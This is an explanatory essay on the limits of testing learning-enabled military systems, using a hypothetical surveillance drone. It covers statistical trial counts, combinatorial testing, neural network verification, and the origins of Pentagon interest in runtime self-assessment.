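# Why the Pentagon turned to runtime self-assessment when learning systems could not be fully tested

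## What military testing is meant to establish before a system is fielded

Runtime self-assessment means that a machine checks, while it is working, whether it is staying within its limits or is likely to succeed at its task. Either the machine's own software or a separate program monitoring it can do the checking. In the United States, the idea has drawn support since about 2010 from defence test officials and from the expert panels that advise the Pentagon. They worried that autonomous and learning machines meet too many different conditions to test them all in advance, so some of the checking would have to happen in the field.

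That worry makes sense only in light of what the Pentagon normally expects from test and evaluation. It uses these trials and analysis to learn what a system can do, both before and after fielding it, which means issuing it to operational units. The trials produce data, and evaluators judge what the data mean for people who will depend on the system, usually in places where nobody has tried it.

### Verification and validation

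Imagine an ordinary small surveillance drone that patrols roads and open country with a camera pointed at the ground. A trained vision model picks out vehicles, and the drone radios their positions to an operator. Conventional hand-written software controls the flight. The drone carries no weapons, and it can break off and return to base when there is reason to doubt its results.

Verification means showing that the drone meets its stated requirements. If the requirement is to find a certain share of vehicles in daylight from a certain height, testers park vehicles at known positions, fly the drone over them and count how many it finds. Validation means showing that the drone does what its users need in real use. A patrol commander, for example, may need to know whether the road ahead is clear. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*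 (2025) makes the same distinction in its glossary, where verification is measured against a specification and validation against the sponsor's operational need.

A system can meet its specification and still be no use to troops. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical agents and analyses the samples with machine learning. If the contract rewards a high rate of detection, the training process will penalise missed attacks heavily and false alarms will rise, possibly until troops cannot use the detector. The drone has the same weakness, because a vision model that flags every shed and boulder will miss very few lorries but raise many false alarms.

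Both words also have narrower senses in official documents. The glossary of *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's binding policy on operational testing, applies them only to models and simulations. Machine learning engineers use "validation data" to mean examples set aside for tuning a model during training, well before anyone asks whether the model suits a mission.

### Who tests, and what the results decide

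Developmental testing is meant to find faults and measure performance during design and development, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. Contractors and government test teams share the work. One of the main products is a description of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the drone, this stage would mean many flights over a test range, with instruments recording the camera's images and the vision model's outputs.

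The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the under secretary's Office of the Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments published both guidebooks. The under secretary must approve the developmental test strategy for one category of major programmes under oversight. For other programmes under oversight, the under secretary independently analyses the test data and advises the official who decides whether the programme goes forward.

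Operational testing has representative users operate the system in realistic conditions. Under the instruction, initial operational testing must use systems representative of the production version, trained operators and realistic combat conditions, including the threats the system is expected to meet. The Department of Defense also allows the developer's employees to take part only to the extent that they would help run or maintain the system in real deployments. An operational test of the drone would give it to an ordinary reconnaissance unit and set that unit against opponents who hide their vehicles.

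Each military department has its own operational test agency to plan and run these trials. The agency reports to the chief of its service, not to the office buying the system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who ranks above the agencies, advises the Secretary of Defense, chooses which programmes to oversee and reports on them independently. Staff cuts in 2025 reduced the capacity of the Director's office for oversight, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

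The results of initial operational testing inform the decision to begin full-rate production of a major weapon, or to field or fully deploy a software system. Test agencies tell the people making these decisions whether the system is effective and suitable. The instruction defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so testers assess the unit and its equipment together. Suitability covers whether the unit can keep the system working in the field, including its reliability, maintenance, safety and training. A companion programme of live-fire testing examines whether the system survives attack and whether its weapons do the intended damage.

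Operational testers can assess pre-production versions of a system, and they carry out follow-on tests when the system, its mission or the threat changes. The initial operational test still matters most, because it provides the last large body of independent evidence before the Pentagon commits to buying in quantity.

### What readers of a test report assume

A test campaign has a limited number of trials, but commanders and purchasing officials want to know how the system will behave in situations nobody tested. To predict this from the trial results, they rely on assumptions that seldom need stating for a conventional aircraft or gun.

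Military tests assume that someone has written down what the system should do in terms testers can measure. For this reason, Pentagon policy calls for developmental testers to take part while officials are still drafting the requirements. The Department of Defense concedes in its autonomy guidebook that testers have often had little part in that work on traditional systems.

They also assume that testers can infer behaviour between the points they tested. The Department of Defense explains in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems why this works for physical equipment. Engineers can describe an aircraft's envelope simply, as a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and a set of permissible weather conditions. Within that envelope, behaviour generally changes smoothly and slowly, so an aircraft that handles well at two neighbouring speeds will almost certainly handle well at a speed between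 them.

The statistical method called design of experiments relies on this regularity. Testers choose conditions that spread their trials efficiently across the envelope, then use the results to estimate performance between the tested points. The estimates are sound if the system's response is continuous and if the scatter at the tested points fairly indicates how wrong the estimates could be. Testers must also know which factors matter. A 2019 briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the Pentagon, listed that knowledge among the things testers of autonomous systems could no longer count on (Tate, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*).

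Physical systems can change abruptly, but testers usually know from science where to look for these changes. An aircraft's behaviour can change rapidly close to the speed of sound. Two-way voice communication becomes much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers who know this in advance can run extra trials near those conditions and trust their estimates elsewhere.

Testing also assumes that the article tested is the same as the article fielded. The instruction's rules on production-representative articles are meant to make sure of this. Manufacturers should build hardware test articles with the parts, tools and processes they intend to use in full-rate production. Officials must review any major manufacturing change that could affect performance, in case it requires changes to the test plan.

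The conclusions in test reports on crewed systems also depend on the crew's ability to notice changed conditions and adjust. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so. Without an operator, the machine itself has to adapt, and testers have to find out whether it can.

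Autonomy also changes the kind of claim that testers must support. Tate observed that military testing had usually tried to establish what a system can do, whereas for safety-critical systems it is harder and more important to confirm what the system will not do. On this view, autonomous systems belong with the safety-critical ones. A few dozen flights may be enough to show that the drone can find lorries, but it is harder to show that it will never report a school bus as a missile launcher. To support a claim like that, engineers often assemble an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

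### Learning systems and frozen models

A learning system has at least one component whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. In the drone, that component is the vision model. Its developers collected aerial photographs, labelled the vehicles in them, and ran a training program that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels closely enough. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, draws the same contrast with conventional systems, in which programmers code the decision logic by hand. Because nobody wrote a rule for what a lorry looks like from above, testers cannot consult one to find out how the drone will respond to a lorry covered in snow.

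Developers usually stop training a model once they are satisfied with it. This "frozen" model does not change after fielding unless its developers replace it. Other models keep learning in the field and change their behaviour in response to what they encounter. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. Testers would want to know whether that adaptation was sensible and what the vehicle would now do on other brown ground. Their earlier results would also no longer fully describe the vehicle, because its behaviour had changed since the tests.

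Most fielded military learning systems appear to use frozen models with periodic updates. The official guidance contains no count, but this inference is fairly safe because the autonomy guidebook describes the problems of learning in the field as "not yet widespread". The Department of Defense's operational test manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training from labelled examples that produced the drone's vision model, and provides for the use of test data "when intended learning is complete". The manual also allows for models that continue learning, since test plans must state when and how often developers train their models and whether any training happens during the tests.

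A frozen learning model is hard to test mainly because its performance in tested conditions is a poor guide to its performance in untested ones. Machine learning models can respond sharply to small changes in their inputs, and testers usually have no physical theory to predict where this will happen. Change over time explains little of the difficulty, because between updates the aircraft flies with the same vision model that testers examined. Each update raises the familiar question of how much testing to repeat.

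Freezing the model also doesn't stop the conditions around it from changing. If the drone was trained on photographs of dry country in summer, its first winter patrol will expose it to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Commanders can also cause distribution shift by changing the mission. The autonomy guidebook describes a similar aircraft, an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and was meant for a low-intensity conflict. Commanders might later need it in a major war where satellite navigation is unavailable.

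### Checks made during operation

Tate counted run-time monitors, which are software that watches a system at work, among the traditional sources of evidence for an assurance case, along with others such as formal proof and a trained human operator. But the phrase "runtime monitoring" now covers arrangements that have little in common except that they run while the system is operating.

The simplest is a monitor that checks an external safety limit. On the drone, it would compare position, height and remaining fuel with fixed values, such as the boundary of the permitted airspace or the fuel needed to get home. Engineers can write these limits down and test the monitor against them without knowing how the vision model works. If the monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the drone is about to break a limit, the arrangement is called runtime assurance. It does not protect against the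 vision model mistaking lorries for sheds while the drone stays within its permitted airspace.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares the camera's current images with the data developers used to build the model. Snow, smoke or a replacement camera might set it off. An alarm means that the image is unusual, not that the model is wrong. The vision model may cope well with a snowy road, while a lorry parked under a tree may cause it to fail on a sunny road that closely resembles thousands of its training photographs.

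Competence self-assessment is more ambitious, because the system estimates how likely it is to succeed at a given task in given conditions, such as finding the vehicles on a particular road in the current light. A commander would find this estimate far more useful than a bare alarm, but it is much harder to check. The autonomy guidebook's glossary defines runtime monitoring as a way to determine whether a system satisfies or violates "a correctness specification". That definition works well for an airspace boundary, but a single estimate of success has no such specification. If the drone rates a task as likely to succeed and then fails, the estimate may still have been reasonable, and only a record of many tasks can show whether the drone's confidence is justified.

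Designers can combine these checks. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a decision module that chooses at each moment between a learned model and a more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the system is in a state that was rare during training, whether the input or output falls outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. Combining the checks is sensible, but evidence that the module performs one of them well does not show that it performs the others well. For example, proof that the drone cannot leave its airspace does not show that it will detect smoke over the road.

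Whatever raises the alarm, the system needs a fallback action. The drone can easily return to base, and the only consequence is that a road goes unwatched for a few hours. An interceptor missile already on its way to a target has far fewer options.

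## Why the conditions a learning system will meet cannot all be tested

The argument that testing cannot settle whether a learning system is ready for use has four premises. There are too many conditions to try. The worst failures are rare, so ruling them out takes an impractical number of trials. Results under the tested conditions don't reliably predict what happens under the conditions between them. Test results also go out of date when the model, the mission or the enemy changes. The first premise is the easiest to understand but the weakest on its own.

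### Counting the conditions

Suppose testers describe the surveillance drone's surroundings with only five factors, and divide each into a few rough categories.

| Factor | Categories | Number | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, haze, rain, snow, fog, dust | 6 | 6 |
| Terrain | desert, farmland, forest, town and four others | 8 | 48 |
| Clutter | five levels, from bare ground to a crowded scrapyard | 5 | 240 |
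| Camera | clean, dirty, scratched, misted, newly replaced | 5 | 1,200 |
| Enemy action | none, netting, decoys, smoke, paint, dazzling the camera | 6 | 7,200 |

The numbers multiply because any weather can occur over any terrain, with any amount of clutter and so on. Adding four kinds of light and three flying heights would bring the total to 86,400. At ten test flights a day, a team would need about two years to fly each combination on the shorter list once, and nearly 24 years for the longer one. The categories are also crude. "Snow" covers both a light dusting and a drift up to the windscreen, and one flight in snow shows only whether the drone found that lorry on that day.

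Systems that plan their own actions can face many more combinations of conditions. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists the factors that combine as the system's current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission context and the courses of action open to it. The study calls the growth in combinations a "state-space explosion" and concludes that testers could never try even a representative sample. It exempts simple automation such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a threshold on one easily understood sensor.

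Their conclusion goes too far as a claim about size. Pollsters don't need a bigger sample for a big country than for a small one, and the same holds for testers who draw conditions at random, in proportion to how often the drone will meet them. If the drone finds 180 of 200 vehicles in such a sample, its overall detection rate is about 90 per cent, give or take four percentage points. That margin depends on the number of trials, so it would be the same for 7,200 possible combinations or seven trillion.

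The sampling objection depends on testers knowing how often each condition will occur. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers will know this for autonomous systems, even with no enemy involved. Nobody can say in advance how many wartime patrols will take place in fog, over towns or with a scratched camera.

Testers can put a useful limit on the wartime failure rate even if they know only roughly how common each condition, such as a type of weather, will be. The overall failure rate is an average of the failure rates in each condition, weighted by how common the conditions are. Suppose random tests show that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If no condition is more than ten times as common in war as it was in the tests, the wartime failure rate cannot exceed ten times the tested rate, so it stays below one in 100.

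An enemy can break that bound, because an enemy chooses some of the conditions. For example, a pattern of netting that hides a lorry from the vision model might appear in only one test out of 5,000 and hardly affect the average failure rate. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every lorry, making it 5,000 times as common as it was in testing, so the failure rate measured in testing no longer applies.

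### How many trials a rare failure takes

Even with a perfect random sample, rare failures take many trials to rule out. Suppose the drone has a fixed chance *p* of failing in each trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* need enough trials to make a clean run unlikely, at most 5 per cent, if the rate were really that high:

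(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so the required number of failure-free trials is about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of one in 100, testers need 299 failure-free trials. For one in 1,000 they need 2,995, and for one in a million about three million. If one trial fails, the total number required rises to about 4.7/*p*.

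Whether an error rate of one in 1,000 is good enough depends on the job. At that rate, a drone that examines 500 objects a day would make a mistake every other day on average. That may be acceptable for a surveillance aircraft whose operator checks each report. A weapon that selected its own targets would need a much lower rate, and testers would need proportionally more trials to demonstrate it.

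The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Twenty lorries photographed on one flight share the same light, weather and camera, so they count as fewer than twenty independent trials.

The best-known use of this arithmetic comes from civilian cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, took as their benchmark the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They asked several questions that later discussions can easily run together:

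- To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that benchmark, developers would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.
- To measure a death rate near the benchmark to within 20 per cent, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.
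- If the cars were in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, developers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. The same fleet would take about 500 years.

The figure of 275 million is therefore a best case, in which nothing goes wrong, and the figure of 11 billion is for a harder comparison between two similar rates. Test driving works poorly for assessing the rate of deaths, but reasonably well for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same fleet could show in about a month that its rate of reported crashes was no higher than the human rate, provided it had no crashes.

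A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, questioned the assumption of a 100-car fleet and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size consists of cars that people have already bought, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. Military fleets are usually smaller, and most of their hours accumulate in peacetime, when no adversary is trying to deceive their cameras.

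Engineers had met the same problem in conventional software long before. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control systems that can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

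Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined "reliability growth" models, which use the record of past bugs to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. Engineers might use these models to extrapolate to the required level without testing all the way there. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate. They did find that testing to the required level would take only a little over a year if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

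Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program, then after *t*₀ failure-free hours the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours first. Someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours and is confident that it will run for a million is basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

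Computers have since made some trials much easier to run in large numbers. Testers can run millions of stored photographs through the drone's vision model, and a simulator can produce more. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast simulation had eased the shortage of trials. Confidence then depends on other things, such as whether the simulated tests and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For the drone, a million computer-generated snowy roads would need to resemble real snow closely enough. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. How much testers can establish depends on the system, the money available and what else they know about the system.

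The shortage of trials therefore affects any system whose permitted failure rate is very low, and it has little to do with machine learning.

### What happens between the tested points

Aircraft testers can infer what happens between their trials because an aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly. Conventional software does not allow this, since a single wrong character can change the output completely. Engineers rely instead on a specification of correct behaviour and a measure of how much of the program their tests have exercised, both of which are weaker for a learned model.

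A specification can require the drone to find vehicles, but nobody can define a vehicle in terms of pixels, which is why the developers used machine learning. According to *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because people write them by analogy with human behaviour. An instruction to "report vehicles on the road" is enough for a human scout, who knows without being told that a burnt-out wreck, a toy and a picture of a lorry on a billboard don't count.

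Engineers use code coverage to measure how thoroughly they have tested conventional software. The strict standard for life-critical aviation software requires tests in which every decision in the code takes every possible outcome, and each condition within a decision independently changes the result. If the drone's flight software contains the rule "return to base if fuel is low or the radio link is lost", testers must show that low fuel alone triggers the return, and that a lost link alone does too. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the usual cost of meeting this standard at 85 to 90 per cent or more of the software budget.

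The standard works because the program's decisions are visible in its code. In a neural network, the decisions depend on millions of numbers adjusted during training, while the code mostly multiplies and adds, so testing the network on one photograph of an empty field may run almost every line. Researchers have proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of the network's internal units that a set of tests activates. NIST considers it far from clear that neuron coverage has much to do with correctness or safety.

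*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much can go wrong in conditions that a tester leaves out. It studied four small, openly available models that answer written questions about pictures. Wan and Wang took 1,500 questions and damaged the pictures in five ways, including blur and added noise, and the wording in five ways, including typing errors and odd capitals, each at four strengths. Every question had one clean version, 40 versions with damage to either the picture or the wording, and 400 with damage to both. Wan and Wang ran all of these versions, so they could simulate a tester who tried only a few and check what that tester would have missed.

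Each of the two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, answered some questions correctly in the clean version and in all 40 versions with a single kind of damage. The models still got between 26 and 29 per cent of these questions wrong in at least one of the 400 combinations of damage. In one case, a model correctly gave the colour of an object as black when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few misread letters, but answered brown when both problems were present.

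Passing the harshest tests does not guarantee that a system will pass milder ones. In Wan and Wang's tests, 11 to 14 per cent of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength damage failed under some other condition. Chance variation in the models' answers explains little of this, because about 90 per cent of the failures recurred on a second run, whereas fewer than 1 per cent of comparable passes turned into failures.

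The result is limited evidence about the drone, because answering questions is a different task from detecting vehicles, and larger models may be steadier. Wan and Wang also generated each level of damage separately, so a severe typing error could fall on a different word from a mild one, and the harshest test was not strictly a worse version of the others.

Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combined tests failed, even though more than a quarter of the questions had a weak spot. A random sample would have found this low average failure rate, which is the right measure for a user who meets ordinary conditions by chance. An enemy who can search for weak spots would care much more about how many lorries have one.

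### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can address the gaps between tests by using mathematical proof to cover a whole set of inputs at once. For a neural network, the usual aim is to prove "local robustness". Given a photograph that the network labels correctly, this means proving that the network assigns the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount in each pixel.

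*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main verification technique, which is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network could produce. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two inputs that can each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The second input cancels out, so the answer is twice the first input and must lie between −2 and 2. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges doesn't account for the cancellation, so it adds two ranges of −2 to 2 and gets a range of −4 to 4.

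That wider range is safe because it contains every possible answer, but it may be too loose to prove anything. If it includes values that would change the label, the verifier's result is inconclusive. Better methods track how each quantity depends on the original inputs. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and examine each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Memory is often the practical limit, since much of the calculation has to fit on a single graphics processor.

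An annual competition shows which problems researchers set for these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 groups of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 groups, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 problems included:

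- Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five inputs such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Here engineers can write down meaningful rules about which turn the network should advise.
- Vision transformers, a modern type of image model, which the organisers' contributors had cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 adjustable numbers. On clean test images these models were right only about 60 per cent of the time.
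- A simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, with a much smaller network in place of the original model's core.
- An older image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, for which some problems changed only a single pixel.

Large networks can therefore sometimes be verified if the question is narrow enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for one image on a network with 19 convolutional layers, close to a standard design for image recognition. The tools may also improve quickly. Two researchers, with an AI system writing the code, took two months to build the tool that came second in the 2026 competition.

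For the drone, the narrow range of changes that a proof covers is a harder problem than the size of the network. The vision transformer problems allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Fresh snow changes the picture far more, and nobody has a formula for all images of lorries in snow. To get closer to real changes, one group of problems in the competition uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof then covers whatever the second network can generate, and someone still has to show that its images match reality.

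Verification could therefore give the drone's developers guarantees about how the system handles tiny changes to particular photographs. It could also work well for a small network whose inputs are a few physical measurements. But it cannot yet show that the drone will find vehicles in a country where it has never flown.

### How test evidence goes out of date

Even after testers have done all they can, developers may retrain the vision model on new photographs. The new model may be better on average and still get some images wrong that the old one got right. Strictly speaking, the earlier trials tested a different model. Haugh and colleagues make the same point about proofs, since any change to a formally verified system may invalidate the proof until someone repeats the work.

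Frequent updates make it harder to show that a system rarely fails. If developers issue a new model every month and testers fly 100 trials on each without a failure, those trials support a failure rate below about 3 per cent for each version. After 30 months the team will have flown 3,000 trials, but it can claim a rate of one in 1,000 only by assuming that all 30 models behave alike. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

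Haugh and colleagues call for periodically retesting a model that keeps learning in the field. They also call for a way to predict how further learning might change it, which conventional testing has not required.

A frozen model avoids these problems, but the evidence that it works can still stop applying when the mission changes. *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation by the NIST computer scientist Kuhn, gives an example of models used to detect whether a satellite image contained an aeroplane. A model trained on about 21,000 images from Southern California performed worse on images from Northern California. A model trained on only about 11,000 images from Northern California showed no such drop on images from Southern California.

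To explain this, the researchers described each image by 12 features, divided each feature into three levels, and looked at which pairs of levels occurred together. About 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2 per cent of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. The model trained on the northern images had therefore seen more of the combinations it would meet in the other region, even though its training set was smaller. This is one case, explained afterwards, and Kuhn presented the idea as promising but in need of further study. Still, the drone's owners could use such a comparison before a deployment to identify which conditions are new.

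Test teams do not have to start from nothing after each change. How much they can reuse depends on what has changed:

- If the developers replace only the vision model, earlier tests of the flight software remain valid as long as the two parts exchange the same kinds of information and the new model does not overload the drone's computer.
- Labelled photographs from earlier campaigns can serve again. Running the new model over them takes little time and shows whether it has lost any old abilities. The set becomes less useful as independent evidence if developers keep adjusting their models to do well on it.
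- If only the mission changes, results from conditions common to both missions still apply, and testers can concentrate on the unfamiliar ones.

Failures of old models also show where to look for failures in new ones. Wan and Wang ranked their 400 combinations by how often other models had failed on them, then tried the top 25 on the Qwen models with pictures not used in the ranking. They found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65 to 68 per cent when they started with the harshest combinations. The old results made testing more efficient, but testers still had to run the new model.

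Military testers already work partly this way. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes an Air Force workshop at which a representative of one test squadron said the squadron checks whether upgrades have broken a system's original capabilities. Jane Pinelis, who then led work on AI assurance at the Pentagon's AI office, favoured smaller, more frequent tests in varied settings over one large test at the end.

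### How much a few well-chosen trials can do

A sceptic could fairly reply that nobody has ever tested a complex system exhaustively. The services have fielded fighter aircraft for a century without testing them at every combination of speed, height, weight and weather. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of explosives, which the Pentagon fields after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million, although no test programme could confirm such numbers statistically.

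The reply is correct, and it shows that being unable to test everything does not by itself make a system untrustworthy. But machine learning makes the old problem worse, because engineers lack some of the knowledge that used to make up for missing tests. With explosives, they understand the chemistry, can test a fuse or a casing separately, and can add a safety margin by making parts stronger than they need to be. There is no comparable theory of when a learned vision model will fail, and nobody knows how to build one that is twice as strong as necessary.

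Designed experiments can still estimate broad trends from a few dozen flights, such as how quickly the drone's detection rate falls as haze thickens. But they can't rule out a sudden failure in a narrow range of conditions between those tested, which is why Sparrow and colleagues doubt that they can adequately cover a complex autonomous system.

Combinatorial testing more directly addresses the number of possible combinations. It relies on the observation that most software failures require only a few factors to coincide. NIST reports that nearly all known failures involve six or fewer. Testers can therefore try to cover every combination of a few factors and skip most combinations of all the factors. Each test covers many pairs of settings at once. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 complete combinations, but *FairSense* (2025), a paper on testing systems that use machine learning,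 notes that 12 well-chosen tests include every possible pair.

The same idea lets testers measure what they have left out. Kuhn uses an example with four factors, each either on or off. The factors form six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. One set of four tests covers 19 of them, or 79 per cent, and the tester can list the missing five. The calculation requires no access to the model's internals, so it works for a neural network as well as for ordinary code.

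In NIST studies of conventional software, combinatorial testing found as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*. NIST also cites a 2023 experiment on automated driving in which covering every combination of three factors exposed all the types of fault under study, while random testing sometimes missed some. The method has reached defence testers too. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, includes a short course from a 2025 defence and aerospace test workshop.

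For the drone, covering every pair of conditions in the five-factor table would take at least 48 flights instead of 7,200, because each of the eight kinds of terrain must be tested in each of the six kinds of weather. But some failures occur only when more than two factors combine. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in automated mode as a four-factor case: a white lorry, a bright sky, the lorry's height and its angle to the car. Covering every combination of three factors in the drone's table would take at least 288 flights. Covering every combination of five would take all 7,200, because the table has only five factors. The method saves the most tests when a system has dozens of factors and failures depend on only a few.

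Learned models can also produce different results for two photographs in the same category. If the drone finds one lorry in a snowy forest with a dirty camera, testers have covered that combination but still do not know whether it would find the next lorry there. In Wan and Wang's data, sets of 25 tests, a sixteenth of the total, covered every pair of their factors but found just 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions in the Qwen models. Trying the harshest combinations first did better. Covering pairs is efficient, but it misses too many weak spots for a pass to prove that a model is reliable.

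### The limit on confidence

Testing can still give only limited confidence, and how much depends on the claim. After 3,000 trials without a failure in randomly chosen conditions, testers could tell a commander with 95 per cent confidence that this version of the drone fails less than once in 1,000 times in conditions like those of the test. They could also report where it performs badly and which combinations of conditions they never tried. The same trials would not support a claim of one failure in a million, or a claim about camouflage that the enemy has yet to invent. Testers could apply the results to next year's model only if they had good reason to think that it behaved like this one.

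The first claim may be enough for an unarmed drone that can turn back when uncertain, but it probably would not be for a weapon that chose its own targets. Better test design and knowledge from outside the tests can narrow the gap. A check made during operation might also help, but it would be software with its own failure rate, which testers would need trials to measure.

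## How advisory studies and DARPA made the case for checks during operation

Pentagon scientists complained about a shortage of test evidence in 2010 and had made runtime checks, which are made during operation, an official research goal by 2015. The shortage was a reason to seek other kinds of assurance, but not enough to single out runtime checks, since engineers could also develop better proofs, give the system easier jobs or keep a person in charge of it. The documents from those years show what further reasons the scientists needed to arrive at runtime checks.

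### The Air Force's missing method

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) set out the research the service would need over the next decade to have the right capabilities by 2030. The office of Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, carried out the study, which represented his views, not official policy. Dahm wanted research to reduce operating costs as much as to produce new weapons. Manpower was the largest of those costs, and he saw two main ways to reduce it. One was to use autonomous systems, and the other was to improve human performance, by means ranging from better controls to drugs and implants.

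Dahm believed that engineers could already build systems with far more autonomy than any the Air Force used, but that the difficulty of certifying them held the service back. A highly adaptive system can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them, so he concluded that such systems were "inherently unverifiable by today's methods". The Air Force could therefore certify them only for fairly trivial uses. He called the lack of a way to establish trust in them the greatest technical barrier to gaining the benefits of autonomy in the near to medium term.

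This argument relies on the number of possible inputs, but a large number alone doesn't stop testers from measuring an average failure rate. His conclusion holds for systems whose failures would have severe consequences, but not for every adaptive system.

Dahm also argued that a rival that did not insist on certification could field highly autonomous systems sooner, because building such a system is easy compared with developing a method to certify it. He wanted the Air Force to lead the search for new verification methods, which he thought might take a decade or more, and he did not suggest dropping the certification requirement.

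Under one of the report's four "grand challenges", researchers would build software that could take over some of the decisions made in an air operations centre, such as planning deployments and managing supplies. They would run it on recorded or realistic data and compare its decisions with those of human operators. At the same time, they would develop general methods for estimating how much confidence the software deserved across all the situations it might face. Dahm set a target of 2017 for a demonstration.

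That was a request for better evidence about a system as a whole, and it did not depend on a monitor. The report did list embedded diagnostics and health monitoring, which work during operation, among the supporting technologies for trusted autonomous systems. But engineers normally use those tools to find worn or broken equipment, whereas Dahm was worried about working equipment that makes a bad decision.

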